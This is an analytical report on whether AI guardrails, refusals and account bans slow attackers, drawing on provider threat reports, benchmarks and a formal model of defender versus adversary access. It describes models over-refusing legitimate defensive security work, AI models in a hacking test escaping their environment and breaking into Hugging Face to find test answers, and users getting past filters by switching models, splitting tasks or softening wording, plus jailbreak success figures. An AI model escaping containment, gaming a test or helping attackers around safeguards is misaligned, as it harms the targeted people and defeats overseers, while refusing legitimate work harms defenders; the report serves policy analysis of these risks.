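Anthropic had similar luck with three Iranian accounts, whose users hid behind VPNs and foreign phone numbers but repeatedly told Claude their real locations, institutions and roles. It also traced about 70 fake news sites to a single Claude account and a French advertising agency. The sites had published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. Shared web hosting helped investigators connect the sites, but they could also examine the instructions used to generate the articles. Recorded Future couldn't see the instructions given to CopyCop's private model, and had to guess which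 model it was from stray lines of text.

Providers sometimes need outside tips to catch these operations. Anthropic found a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from investigators at All Eyes on Wagner, and one in Kenya after a tip from OpenAI. Providers also cannot track material once it leaves their platforms, so Anthropic used public sources and other companies' data to find out how far it had spread.

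### Attackers who use several models

An attacker can use both hosted and private models. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that it was increasingly finding people who seemed to use several models. One example was a Russian operation that used ChatGPT to write video prompts, apparently for use in another model.

Anthropic describes a China-based military researcher who ran a self-hosted model on an internal network but still used Claude to build software for planning attacks on an opponent's radars and air defences. The researcher produced about 16 modules and 12 versions of the whole suite with Claude's help, and also connected the software to the private model. This is better evidence than the Russian espionage case because we know this user could self-host. The private model was apparently not a full substitute for Claude in writing the software. Anthropic doesn't say which model it was,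 so we can't tell whether a better one would have been.

Hosted models can also help to build systems that later run without them. A consultant in Mali, who probably worked with the state intelligence service, used Claude to develop a platform for monitoring about 25 million SIM cards. The platform uses local models. Anthropic's ban on the consultant interrupted further development but did not affect the copy that the service was already using. A group in Yemen that was developing guided weapons had also already built a simulation toolkit that it could use offline. In such cases, guardrails have to work during development, because a ban cannot remove a finished system.

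Providers can at least warn each other when an attacker combines several hosted models. A China-based company with more than 20 dating apps used Claude to play over 4,700 invented people, who talked to at least 25,000 users during two weeks in April 2026. Other companies' models suggested replies for paid workers and edited pictures. Each conversation looked like ordinary role play, so Claude stayed in character in nearly all the exchanges Anthropic sampled. Claude lacked the wider context, which is the problem Narayanan and Kapoor describe. But Anthropic could see the activity across many accounts, so it banned them and told the other providers.

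### Biological research

The September report describes five cases of biological research that could help make weapons but also has medical uses. Anthropic does not claim that any of the scientists intended harm.

One case gives unusually direct evidence that a filter reduced the help a user received. A researcher planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. Filters on Anthropic's stronger models block this kind of work, so the researcher used two weaker ones, Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic thinks these models provided mainly clerical help with data analysis and study design, and much less help than a stronger model would have.

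That is the company's own estimate. The researcher was using Sonnet 4, which was about a year old when Anthropic discovered the activity in May 2026. If open-weight models trail the best hosted ones by about four months, as Mozilla estimates, the researcher could probably have downloaded a better model. People who could replace a restricted model don't always do so, even when they have good reason to.

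Other users found a way around the filters. In May 2026, a filter blocked a request involving a grant application for research that would have made the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. Anthropic traced the request to a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where it doesn't offer Claude. The platform's developers used a competitor's model for questions that Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator regained access within days.

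The filters didn't interfere with the remaining three cases. In about an hour, a customer of an unauthorised reseller had Claude Opus 5 draft a complete grant application about orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. The filters allowed it because it focused on weakening a virus, although the same knowledge could help someone strengthen one. Two other researchers worked on venoms and toxins. Anthropic had designed the filters mainly to stop novices from making known weapons, whereas this was advanced work on new compounds with possible medical uses.

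Anthropic concludes that a filter can't reliably judge intentions in such research, and that it is safest to offer the most advanced biological help only to users it has checked. It also searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Banning everyone connected with those institutions would therefore stop far more harmless work than dangerous work.

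### Lone violent actors

Tests of how models respond give little encouragement that guardrails will stop people who plan violence alone, even though these people are the most likely to lack the skill to run their own model. For *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026), Tech Against Terrorism, a non-profit that works against terrorist activity online, tested 27 models with almost 2,500 prompts based on real ways terrorists might use AI. Around a third of the answers gave meaningful help beyond what a web search would easily find.

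The models fully refused 57% of the time. In another 15% of answers, they began by refusing but then supplied the material. They refused about 80% of requests about explosives, but only about a third of those about knives and similar weapons, improvised chemical weapons or getting firearms. When the stated reason for a request was changed to research and nothing else was changed, the share of requests they complied with rose from 17% to 42%.

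The headline figure is not the chance that a typical user would get help from a typical chatbot, because only four of the 27 models were closed and the benchmark gives an obscure model as much weight as a hugely popular one. Tech Against Terrorism ranked Claude and an open model, Falcon3, as the safest, and found that openness did not separate the safer models from the less safe ones. Two models whose trained refusals had been removed complied with 89% and 100% of requests, so these refusals do reduce compliance while they remain in place.

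The benchmark used single questions in English and covered only 26 of the 151 kinds of misuse the organisation had listed. The organisation regards the results as a minimum, because a real attacker could keep asking. But nobody tested whether a person could carry out an attack with the answers. A single exchange also can't show whether a provider would have noticed the user later and acted.

For someone planning violence, the easiest substitute may be another hosted chatbot. In a separate test by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, eight of ten chatbots helped testers who posed as teenagers planning attacks, according to SOFX's *Eight of ten AI chatbots assisted teen users planning violent attacks*. Claude refused in 68% of its tests and Snapchat's My AI in 54%. Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* reports that Meta AI assisted in 97% of its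 responses and Perplexity in 100%.

A teenager refused by one chatbot could therefore have tried a more helpful one within minutes, without downloading anything. The invented example earlier in this report assumed a substitute would restore only a tenth of the ability an unskilled attacker lost. For basic planning, the real share could be much higher, and one company's refusals would then be much less valuable. Refusals would achieve more if every popular chatbot were about as strict, because the attacker would then have to find a model with its guardrails removed.

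If a user switches to another hosted chatbot, it may also keep records, but these prevent violence only if the company notices a threat and somebody acts on it in time. Tech Against Terrorism counts more than 30 public cases, linked to more than 70 deaths, in which AI helped with terrorism, violent extremism or mass violence. Many of the attackers might have managed without AI, so it did not necessarily cause the deaths. But the cases show that the danger is already real and that guardrails have not kept such people from getting help.

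### Failures before a ban

Anthropic is fairly open about its failures. Claude at first refused to write a report for an operation linked to Chinese security services, but wrote it after further prompting and named ten private citizens as targets for state control. In a related case, it complied over many sessions without any intervention. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian who was building surveillance tools, but was less consistent when the same person divided the work into smaller tasks.

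A successful investigation can still end after most of the damage is done. One user, a former editor-in-chief of the Russian outlet Sputnik Moldova, spread false claims about Moldova's president before the election of 28 September 2025. The report covers disruptions from December onwards, so this ban apparently came at least two months after the vote. But Anthropic says it stopped the French advertising agency before its fake news sites had built a real audience.

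How much a ban slows an attacker depends on how long detection takes and how soon the attacker returns. Suppose an attacker works for three weeks before each ban and needs three days to get back in. The attacker would lose 3 days in every 24, or only one eighth of their time. If detection took three days instead of three weeks, they would lose half their time. Faster detection could therefore do more than a stricter ban, although investigators sometimes have reason to watch an attacker for longer to learn more.

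### What threat reports leave out

A provider sees only its own users. If Anthropic finds 50 hacking groups on Claude, its records would look the same whether five other groups or 5,000 were using private models. The cases prove that some capable adversaries use hosted models, but we can't infer the share from them, so *p* in the formula for marginal value is still unknown. The claim that *most* attackers still use hosted models is plausible for people with little skill, but these reports do not establish it.

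Companies also decide which cases to publish, and they have an obvious reason to choose ones that end with a ban. Martin notes that Anthropic's September report gives no overall figures for the misuse the company detects. Without those figures, readers can't work out how often guardrails stop someone early, or how many routine cases there are for each striking one.

Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000's *OpenAI Does a Sinophobia* criticises an NPR story from June 2025 more sharply. The story's only sources were an OpenAI employee and the company's own threat reports, which let OpenAI "position itself as the good guy". The same worry applies to OpenAI's report on the two Chinese campaigns, because the data-centre campaign targeted OpenAI's own industry and the accounts behind the tariff campaign were linked to others that spread false claims about the company.

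These interests are a reason to check the reports rather than dismiss them. Outside sources support some of the findings. Microsoft had already described the hotel Wi-Fi attacks that GTG-20006 used to reach travellers, and journalists had exposed the product of a surveillance company that later appeared in Anthropic's investigation. Anthropic also made the unflattering admission that attackers lasted for weeks and returned after bans. David Agranovich, who founded Meta's threat-disruption team and now works at Google, pointed out that the public knows about the September cases only because Anthropic investigated and disclosed them. He warned, as Martin reports, that companies will stop publishing such findings if nobody encourages or requires them to.

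Evidence from outside the providers could help fill the gap. When researchers get into an attacker's exposed server, as SOCRadar did with the ransomware affiliates, they may find traces of every model the attacker used, whether hosted or self-run. With enough of these servers, researchers could roughly estimate how many attackers rely on hosted models, though careless attackers would be over-represented.

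## The third view: guardrails and restricted access can delay defenders more than attackers

Guardrails also block harmless requests, and in computer security many of these come from defenders. Defenders take apart malicious software, test whether flaws are exploitable and retrace intruders' steps, so their requests look a lot like an attacker's.

According to the third view, capable adversaries can replace a model that is withheld or refuses their requests faster than ordinary defenders can. A foreign intelligence service can steal a model's weights or distil a copy from its answers, while a hospital's small security team has to obey the law, and its employer may not let it use an unapproved model. A restriction meant to slow attackers could therefore slow defenders more.

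Gomes (2026) argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that most poorer countries can't train a leading model, so open-weight models are one of the few ways they can use AI without depending on a foreign provider. If governments restrict these models without offering a supervised alternative, Gomes expects people to turn to smuggled chips, offshore companies and unapproved tools, where misuse is harder to see. Gomes would rather build safeguards into the chips that run the models.

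### How long each group waits

Commey turns the claim about defenders into mathematics. The developer of an AI model with both helpful and dangerous uses chooses among four policies:

- **Controlled access:** the developer keeps the weights and decides who may use the model.
- **A defender-first window:** selected defenders get the model for a set period, after which the developer publishes the weights with safeguards.
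- **Safeguarded open weights:** the developer publishes the weights immediately, with safeguards that a skilled user can remove.
- **Minimally restricted open weights:** the developer publishes the weights immediately, with few safeguards or none.

Under controlled access, capable adversaries and ordinary defenders both have to wait for a substitute. Commey assumes that each group gets one at a constant rate, so a group that is still waiting has the same chance of getting a substitute next month however long it has already waited. The waits therefore follow an exponential distribution, and the chance that a group has a substitute after t years is 1 − e^(−λt), where λ is its yearly rate. At baseline, defenders have a rate of 0.70 a year and wait 1.43 years on average, while adversaries have a rate of 0.95 a year and wait 1.05 years.

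Commey then adds up the time each group can expect to spend with a substitute, giving less weight to later years. With a discount rate of ρ, the total is:

A = λ / (ρ × (λ + ρ))

This total rises with λ, so under restriction, adversaries get more discounted access time than defenders if and only if they have the higher λ. At the baseline discount rate of 0.35 a year, adversaries get about 2.09 discounted years of access and defenders about 1.90. A group that had the model from the start would get 2.86. On average, the adversaries' advantage is only about two discounted months, and in any particular case a defender might find a substitute first.

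Publishing the weights gives the model to everyone, but it adds nothing for people who would have had a substitute by then anyway. After t years, the average share of the capability that a group owes to the release is e^(−λt). One year on, the baseline rates give these results:

| Group | Average wait under restriction | Chance of a substitute within a year | Capability added by release |
|---|---|---|---|
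| Capable adversaries | 1.05 years | 61% | 39% |
| Ordinary defenders | 1.43 years | 50% | 50% |
| Opportunistic attackers | No realistic prospect | Near 0% | Nearly 100% |

Release therefore helps defenders more than it helps capable adversaries if the model is equally useful to both. Commey's baseline makes the model slightly more useful for attack, with values of 1.10 for adversaries and 0.95 for defenders. Release then adds 0.43 for adversaries and 0.47 for defenders, a much smaller gap. If the model were far better at attack than at defence, adversaries would gain more from release even though they find substitutes sooner.

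### Why opportunistic attackers can reverse the policy

Opportunistic attackers gain the most from release because they would otherwise have had nothing comparable. Suppose that a unit of capability does as much harm in a capable adversary's hands as it prevents in a defender's. At the baseline rates, after a year, release has added 0.50 units of protection and 0.39 units of harm from capable adversaries, a net benefit of 0.11. Opportunistic attackers have gained a full unit of capability. If, as a group, they do more than about a ninth as much harm with it as capable adversaries would, the release does more harm than good. The threshold is lower if some of the damage is permanent, since the developer can't recall published weights.

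This is also why removable safeguards do well in Commey's results. Commey assumes that they deter 62% of opportunistic misuse and make the model 13% less effective for defenders. Capable adversaries remove them. With these figures, publishing with safeguards is much better than publishing without them. The best policy under the baseline assumptions is a defender-first window of 1.72 years, narrowly ahead of immediate release with safeguards. Controlled access comes third and minimally restricted release last.

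The ranking depends heavily on the inputs. Commey tried 2,048 combinations of 13 inputs and found that safeguarded open weights ranked first in 43.6% of them, the defender-first window in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3% and minimally restricted weights in 6.8%. Controlled access ranked first in 2.5% of the combinations with the least opportunistic misuse and 38.2% of those with the most. When Commey widened the input ranges, controlled access ranked first almost as often as safeguarded open weights. These percentages depend on the values Commey chose, so they aren't probabilities that a policy is right.

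The case for restriction looks weakest when the attacker is a state that already has a good substitute for the model. Restriction can then be justified only by the other attackers it stops or the permanent losses it avoids, and defenders still lose whatever the model could have done for them.

### What the model leaves open

Commey calls the inputs illustrative and lists six unmeasured quantities that researchers would need to estimate before using the model to decide on a real release. These include both waiting times, how often providers block legitimate defensive work, and how long defenders take to turn access into working protection, which includes the time to test and install a patch even when an AI writes it quickly.

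Commey also assumes that attackers and defenders find substitutes independently. But when a developer publishes a strong open-weight model, both groups can download it on the same day. Any remaining advantage comes from hardware, skill and permission to use the model. Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI accelerators, the specialised chips that run large models, for its Kimi K3. A state can obtain these much more easily than a small hospital can.

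A bigger problem is that the calculation assumes ordinary defenders under controlled access have no direct use of the model until they find a substitute. That assumption fits a model that a company keeps from the public, but many hosted models are open to anyone who pays. A defender with a subscription loses only the work that the guardrails block, so the strength of the third view depends on how often guardrails block defensive work and how much that matters.

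### The Hugging Face intrusion

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for download, had this problem when an AI agent broke into its systems between 9 and 13 July 2026. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a malicious dataset ran code on one of its servers. The agent then collected passwords and access keys and moved into several internal computer clusters over a weekend. The company's AI-assisted monitoring detected the intrusion.

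The security team wanted AI to go through more than 17,000 recorded actions and work out what the intruder had done. It first tried hosted models, but the job required sending them large amounts of real attack code, and the providers' guardrails blocked the requests. According to Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, the hosted models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which "refused a large part of that work". The team then ran GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own servers and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days. Self-hosting also kept the attack records, and the stolen passwords they mentioned, inside the company.

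Hugging Face called this an "asymmetry problem", because no usage policy constrained the attacker while guardrails blocked the defenders. It didn't yet know who the attacker was. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the intruder was a combination of its own models, which it had been testing for hacking ability with their refusals reduced. The models had escaped the test environment and broken into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* attributes the intrusion mainly to a research model the company used only internally.

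The incident is good evidence that guardrails can block a defender dealing with a real attack. But it isn't evidence of how quickly hostile states or criminal groups find substitutes for restricted models, because none had done so in this case. Hugging Face found a substitute during the investigation, far faster than the average defender in Commey's calculation. It had its own hardware and knew open models unusually well, since hosting them is its business. (It also hosts stripped models, which users downloaded 22 million times in 30 days according to SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways*.) A school or small hospital would probably have taken much longer.

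The harm done by the refusals is also hard to estimate. Commey points out that nobody compared the hosted models with GLM 5.2 on the same records, or reported how many requests were refused and how long an exception would have taken. Hugging Face didn't suggest in its disclosure that the delay let the intruder do more damage. The company advised other defenders to test a self-hosted model and have it ready before an attack, but added that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

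### How often models refuse defenders

The most detailed figures come from *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Scale AI, which supplies AI training data and evaluations. The researchers studied 2,390 requests from a competition in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Every request was legitimate, but the models refused 12.2%.

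The models most often refused some of the most useful work. They refused 43.8% of requests to harden a system (make it more difficult to break into) and 34.3% of requests to analyse malicious software. They refused 18.9% of requests about responding to an incident and none about reading logs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused most often, at 19.5%, followed by GPT-4o at 10.2%. Llama 3.3, an open-weight model, refused 6.6%.

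Models refused 30.5% of requests with words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of other requests. Judging from the published rates, only about one request in 20 contained such a word, and those requests may have differed from the rest in other ways, so the words may not explain the whole gap. The evidence about claims of permission is better because the researchers tested the same tasks with and without the claim. Models refused 21.8% of requests in which students said they were authorised, but 13.7% when the claim was removed. Campbell and colleagues suggest that models had learned to distrust such claims because attackers make them too.

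They worry most about automated defenders. A person who gets a refusal can rephrase the request or do the work by hand, but an AI agent might skip the step and still report that it has secured the system.

These figures are now mainly of historical interest, because all three models date from 2024. The count also includes answers that were too general to be useful. *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 refused legitimate security work in two or three out of five runs, which is a worrying rate but a tiny sample. When the researchers asked leading models to find flaws in code, all had false positive rates between 10% and 50%, so even a model that never refused could waste a lot of a defender's time.

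Neither study shows how often the current guardrails on Claude or ChatGPT block defenders in ordinary work. Providers could measure this by having security professionals review a random sample of blocked requests. Without such figures, it is hard to know whether Hugging Face's experience was typical.

### Verified access for defenders

AI companies' main reply to the third view is to check defenders' identities and then relax the guardrails for them. A model can't tell from a request alone whether a user's claim of permission is true. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) notes that such a claim isn't independent proof of someone's role, and cites research in which AI agents accepted an attack as legitimate security testing. A company that has checked someone's passport or business registration has more evidence of who they are.

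Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) has offered three levels of access since October:

| Level | Work it allows | Who can apply | Target review time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis and checking reported flaws | Organisations and individuals with a paid account | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised test attacks and exploit development | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Two weeks, though reviews currently take longer |
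| Specialized Access | Test attacks on critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | Organisations, for up to 25 users, after a review involving the US government | No set target |

The work that Hugging Face needed help with now falls under Defense Access, the easiest level to obtain. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* indicates that the programme covered Opus and Sonnet models but not Fable during the incident. Hugging Face's disclosure doesn't mention that the company applied.

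A defender who qualifies waits days for a review, instead of Commey's average of 1.43 years. This would remove the adversaries' head start, unless they can gain access the same way. Anthropic therefore requires applicants to use multi-factor authentication and replace their access keys at least every seven days, which would limit thefts like the one that let a ShinyHunters affiliate work for three weeks on a stolen key. From 15 December 2026, even the lowest level will require phishing-resistant logins and will no longer allow long-lived keys. Anthropic also keeps approved users' data by default to look for misuse.

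On 7 April 2026, Anthropic took a more selective approach with Project Glasswing, letting chosen partners use Claude Mythos Preview, an unreleased model, for defensive work. Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Touts AI Cybersecurity Project With Big Tech Partners* (2026) lists Amazon, Apple, Microsoft, Google, Nvidia and two large security companies among the partners. These companies are hardly the slow defenders at issue in the third view. Still, when Microsoft or Apple fixes a flaw, the fix reaches everyone who installs the update, including people who will never have access to the model.

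Glasswing resembled a defender-first window, although Anthropic never published the weights. About two months after it began, Anthropic announced Fable 5, a related model with guardrails for general use. Commey's formula suggests that two months is rather short. A window helps only if defenders have their protection in place before it closes and before adversaries find a substitute. At the baseline rates, where defenders take about five months on average, the chance that they manage this is roughly 32% with a two-month window and 70% with a one-year window. If defenders took two years on average and adversaries three months, defenders would succeed only one time in nine, even with an unlimited window.

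OpenAI began a similar programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026. By April it was expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates the levels of access with a known flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. For ordinary users, GPT-5.5 refused to write code that exploited the flaw. For a verified defender, it wrote the code, which is useful for checking that a patch works, but refused to run it against a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI offered in preview to defenders of critical infrastructure, also ran the code against a live website. After the July intrusion, OpenAI added Hugging Face to the programme.

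### Who is left out

Verification is easiest for established organisations in countries the provider trusts. An earlier October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) says the company considers an applicant's legal environment, including the risk that someone could force the applicant to hand over access. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. These precautions are sensible, but they can exclude an honest security team because of where it works or whom it protects. Glasswing members, by contrast, move to the highest level for current models without a new review.

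Individuals can't get Red Team Access, however skilled they are. A small testing firm without recognised credentials must have been registered for at least a year, employ at least two certified testers and show evidence of recent work. Security firms need separate approval for each service they offer to clients, and Anthropic doesn't yet approve products that let customers give the model their own instructions. These restrictions can also affect hospitals and small businesses, which often rely on outside firms for their security.

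Cost can exclude people too. The volunteers who maintain much of the world's open-source software can apply for Defense Access, but they need a paid account. Anthropic has set aside $35 million in credits for organisations that help such volunteers secure their software.

Anthropic warns that even approved users may find permitted work blocked, but doesn't say how often. Anthropic can also narrow or withdraw their access at its discretion. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argues that such programmes give AI companies a new kind of power, because access to their models has become a competitive advantage in security.

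The intrusion at Hugging Face lasted about four days, so a defender who applied for access after discovering a similar attack could lose half that time to a two-day review. Commey suggests an emergency mode in which a provider unlocks a model for an identified responder, limits the permission to one case and reviews the records afterwards. Until providers offer such a mode, defenders need to apply before they are attacked or have their own model ready, if they can afford the hardware.

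## Whether a refusal stops an operation

A refusal prevents harm only if the attacker then does less damage than they would have done with the model's help. Providers rarely find out whether this happens, because a user who gives up looks the same to them as one who goes elsewhere. In the best-documented case, the user came back about two weeks after the refusal and asked ChatGPT to edit a report on what had happened in the meantime.

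### The campaign against Sanae Takaichi

In mid-October 2025, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who has since become Japan's first female prime minister. Takaichi had publicly criticised the state of human rights in Inner Mongolia, a region of China. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes the request, which already had six parts:

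- post and amplify negative comments about Takaichi
- attack Takaichi's position on immigration, partly through complaints to politicians from email accounts posing as foreign residents
- use fake accounts and local internet users to stir up anger about the cost of living
- accuse Takaichi of far-right leanings
- stoke resentment of American tariffs, to distract from Japan's relations with China
- spread cheerful comments about life in Inner Mongolia

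ChatGPT refused to advise on the plan, and the user stopped sending requests for a while. At the end of October, the user asked it to polish a status report on the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. The report covered the first five parts of the plan and left out Inner Mongolia. It also claimed that the operators had asked Japanese influencers for support.

OpenAI could check some of this because the status report listed the campaign's hashtags. One was an odd Japanese phrase meaning "right-wing symbiont". Investigators found it on X, Blogspot and the art-sharing site Pixiv from late October, next to cartoons accusing Takaichi of far-right connections. Many of the accounts were created in the same weeks. One older X account had insulted a Chinese dissident over several days in January, which ties the campaign to earlier harassment. None of the posts seemed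 to have been generated by OpenAI's models, although one Pixiv user had labelled four of five cartoons as AI-generated.

Hardly anyone saw the campaign. The YouTube videos had single-digit views, most posts on X and Pixiv drew no reaction, and the most viewed cartoon on Pixiv had 108 views. Platforms removed almost 200 of the operators' accounts in the first few days, by the operators' count, so investigators probably missed some of the material.

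The refusal didn't stop the campaign. It may not have withheld much either, since the user had already worked out the main lines of attack. At most it delayed the operators by a couple of weeks, and they would have needed part of that time to set up accounts anyway.

### China's "cyber special operations"

The user also asked ChatGPT to edit reports on a much larger programme of "cyber special operations", covert campaigns against critics of the Chinese Communist Party at home and abroad. According to one report, 300 operators worked in the user's province, and others mentioned similar teams elsewhere in China. The user referred to more than 100 tactics, such as flooding critics' conversations with irrelevant posts and filing false complaints to get their accounts suspended.

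A unit with that many staff and that much practice can plan a smear campaign without a chatbot. Some of its methods barely involve the internet. The user described operators who posed as US immigration officials to warn a dissident that their public statements had broken the law, and plain-clothes officers who put up hostile posters near the homes of a critic's relatives. Another operation spread fake obituaries and gravestone photographs of Jie Lijian, a living dissident. Voice of America's Chinese service had reported the same rumours in 2023, which makes the user's account more believable.

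In one update, the user wrote that the unit had made more than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms. Fewer than 150, or 0.3%, received more than 300 shares or comments. That is little engagement for propaganda, but harassment doesn't need a large audience if the victim sees it. The user claimed that some dissidents had posted less or given up. The user also claimed that operators had provoked Hui Bo, a critic on X, into arguments, reported Hui's replies thousands of times and created dozens of lookalike accounts. OpenAI found that X had restricted Hui's account and that impostors filled the search results for Hui's name, but it couldn't confirm that the complaints had caused the restriction.

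The user's updates mention using AI for monitoring, profiling, translation and writing, mostly with models that the teams ran themselves. One monthly report claimed that teams in the province had experimented with DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, two Chinese open-weight language models, and with YOLOv8, which recognises objects in images. OpenAI could not confirm the claim. Even if true, it would not show that the teams relied on these models, and it does not connect either language model to the campaign against Takaichi.

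Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says* reports that the campaign likely ran on locally hosted Chinese models, but OpenAI's written report says only that the campaign seems to have gone ahead without ChatGPT. A Chinese model could have replaced ChatGPT as the source of advice, but a colleague could equally have done so.

### Four outcomes of a refusal or ban

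What an attacker does after a refusal or ban determines *s* in the formula for marginal value, which is the share of the lost ability that a substitute restores. There are four main possibilities:

- **Abandonment:** the attacker drops the task, so s is 0.
- **Delay:** the attacker regains the same ability after a time, so s is 0 at first and 1 later.
- **A worse substitute:** the attacker carries on with a weaker model or less useful answers, and s is somewhere in between.
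- **An equal substitute:** the attacker soon finds something that does the job just as well, so s is close to 1.

Of these outcomes, finding an equal substitute best describes the Takaichi campaign, at least for planning, because the operators carried out most of the plan that ChatGPT had refused to improve. Other cases are harder to classify, and many attackers go through more than one outcome.

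**Abandonment** is the hardest outcome to document. In the Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic, the operator asked Claude to name real people as militants so that security forces would act against them. Anthropic reports that Claude refused and that the operator switched to a version based on anonymous sources. If the names never appeared, the refusal may have protected those people even though the propaganda continued. Claude also objected, more mildly, to the political bias in a system for scoring the radio station's staff, but the same operator gave the criteria neutral names and kept using them.

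Usually nobody knows what happened after a model refused. The Chinese operators who campaigned against American data centres also asked ChatGPT to insult Li Ying, a dissident known online as "Teacher Li". According to OpenAI, the model refused to write personal attacks. The company doesn't say whether the operators wrote them some other way.

Banning someone who can easily open another account usually only delays them. One person in rural Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts to produce fake news supporting the Awami League, the party that lost power in 2024. Anthropic banned the accounts but expects the operator to try again, and has built ways to recognise the same behaviour. OpenAI found in October 2025 that scam centres also very often try to restart after a disruption, with a few changes to avoid detection. When WhatsApp closed fake investment groups run by a centre that was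 probably in Cambodia, the scammers told their targets, including an OpenAI investigator, that a competitor had falsely reported them.

Organisations with more money can spread their requests over so many accounts that a ban on one hardly matters. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, but its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* describes resellers who supply Chinese AI companies through large networks of fraudulent accounts. During one campaign, the Chinese company MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release.

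Stop News, a Russian operation whose websites pose as news outlets in Africa and Britain, may have ended up with a worse substitute after OpenAI disrupted it in 2024. The operation had used AI-generated images unusually often, but when OpenAI found it again the following year, it was making few of them. It had switched to short videos, apparently made with other companies' tools. By August 2025, its main African account on X had 172 followers, and none of its posts had more than four reposts.

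The evidence that the ban succeeded is mixed. VIGINUM, the French agency that tracks foreign disinformation, noted that the images declined after OpenAI and Meta published reports on the operation, so the publicity may have mattered more than the ban. The operation's new videos also drew about 255,000 views in total on one YouTube channel. OpenAI did lower its rating of the operation's impact, but this was because researchers had discovered that the operation's supposed partnerships with British websites, on which the earlier rating relied, were probably fictional.

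Attackers may also settle for less help from the same model. In another case from OpenAI, ChatGPT refused a Russian-speaking developer's direct requests for malicious code, so the developer asked for ordinary-looking components and probably assembled them elsewhere. Much of this work required detailed knowledge of Windows, and for someone who had it, the refusal was a nuisance. A beginner would have had much more trouble and might have given up without anyone noticing.

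An operator can also get past a refusal by softening the request. A technology company in Istanbul used Claude to build an election-manipulation platform aimed at Malaysia, with about a thousand fake accounts on X. Anthropic says Claude resisted several requests and identified one document as political defamation. Each time, the operator proposed milder wording and carried on. Claude's objections may have toned down some of the text, but they didn't prevent the company from building the platform.

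By contrast, the criminal who never got access to the unreleased Claude model had to settle for models already on sale, and the bird-flu researcher had to use two older models.

**An equal substitute** is often another company's chatbot. In 2024, OpenAI disrupted an influence operation it called A2Z. The next year, Anthropic exposed an operation that used Claude, and OpenAI linked it to the same people. Each company could ban the operators only from its own service, so this could happen without either company being careless. OpenAI didn't compare the quality of the two operations, but the operators had moved from one leading company's models to another's. CopyCop's move to local models falls somewhere between a worse substitute and an equal one, although no refusal or ban is known to have caused it.

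None of these operations clearly ended because of a refusal, but refusals may work more often than these cases suggest. Companies write reports about persistent attackers because those attackers leave something to investigate. Someone who asks one dangerous question, gets no answer and loses interest leaves almost nothing. The documented cases are therefore fair evidence of what determined groups do, but weak evidence about opportunistic attackers.

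### Why one campaign can't settle the question

Measuring the refusal's effect on the Takaichi campaign would require comparing that campaign with a version carried out with ChatGPT's help, which never took place. Without that comparison, the low view counts could have two quite different explanations.

ChatGPT might have made the campaign better by correcting the operators' Japanese. In November they replaced their hashtag with a more idiomatic version that meant the same thing, and one of their cartoons had a Chinese title above a Japanese caption. ChatGPT would probably have corrected both. But the operators could have asked for a translation without explaining what it was for, and ChatGPT would have had little reason to refuse. The mistakes may just mean that nobody checked the work.

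The other explanation is that the campaign would have failed anyway. The Chinese campaign against American data centres used ChatGPT to help with both text and images, and it too attracted little or no attention. The comparison is useful but rough, because the two campaigns had different targets and languages, and platforms had removed many of the anti-Takaichi accounts before people could see their posts. Such operations also typically reached few people, for reasons that have little to do with the quality of the writing.

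OpenAI learned that the campaign had gone ahead when the user returned to ChatGPT for help editing a status report. If the user had edited the report on a private model, the company would have seen only the refusal and might reasonably have counted it as a success. Some of the other refusals that now look successful probably also failed to stop the operation.

A better test would use many operations instead of one. A provider could divide similar campaigns into those its model refused early and those the provider detected only later, then ask social media companies how widely each group's posts spread. The comparison would still be imperfect, because models tend to refuse the users who are most open about their intentions, and those users may be less competent in other ways.

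### Moving between providers

How easily a refused user can find another hosted model that will comply depends partly on how much providers' guardrails differ. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) compared the leading models of four companies in June and July 2026 for FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation. They tested requests about hacking and about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, combining jailbreak techniques that were mostly already public. They counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than 75% of the requests in at least one of these areas.

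| Model | Company | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 chosen by an expert | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | SpaceXAI | 63 | 385 | $58 |
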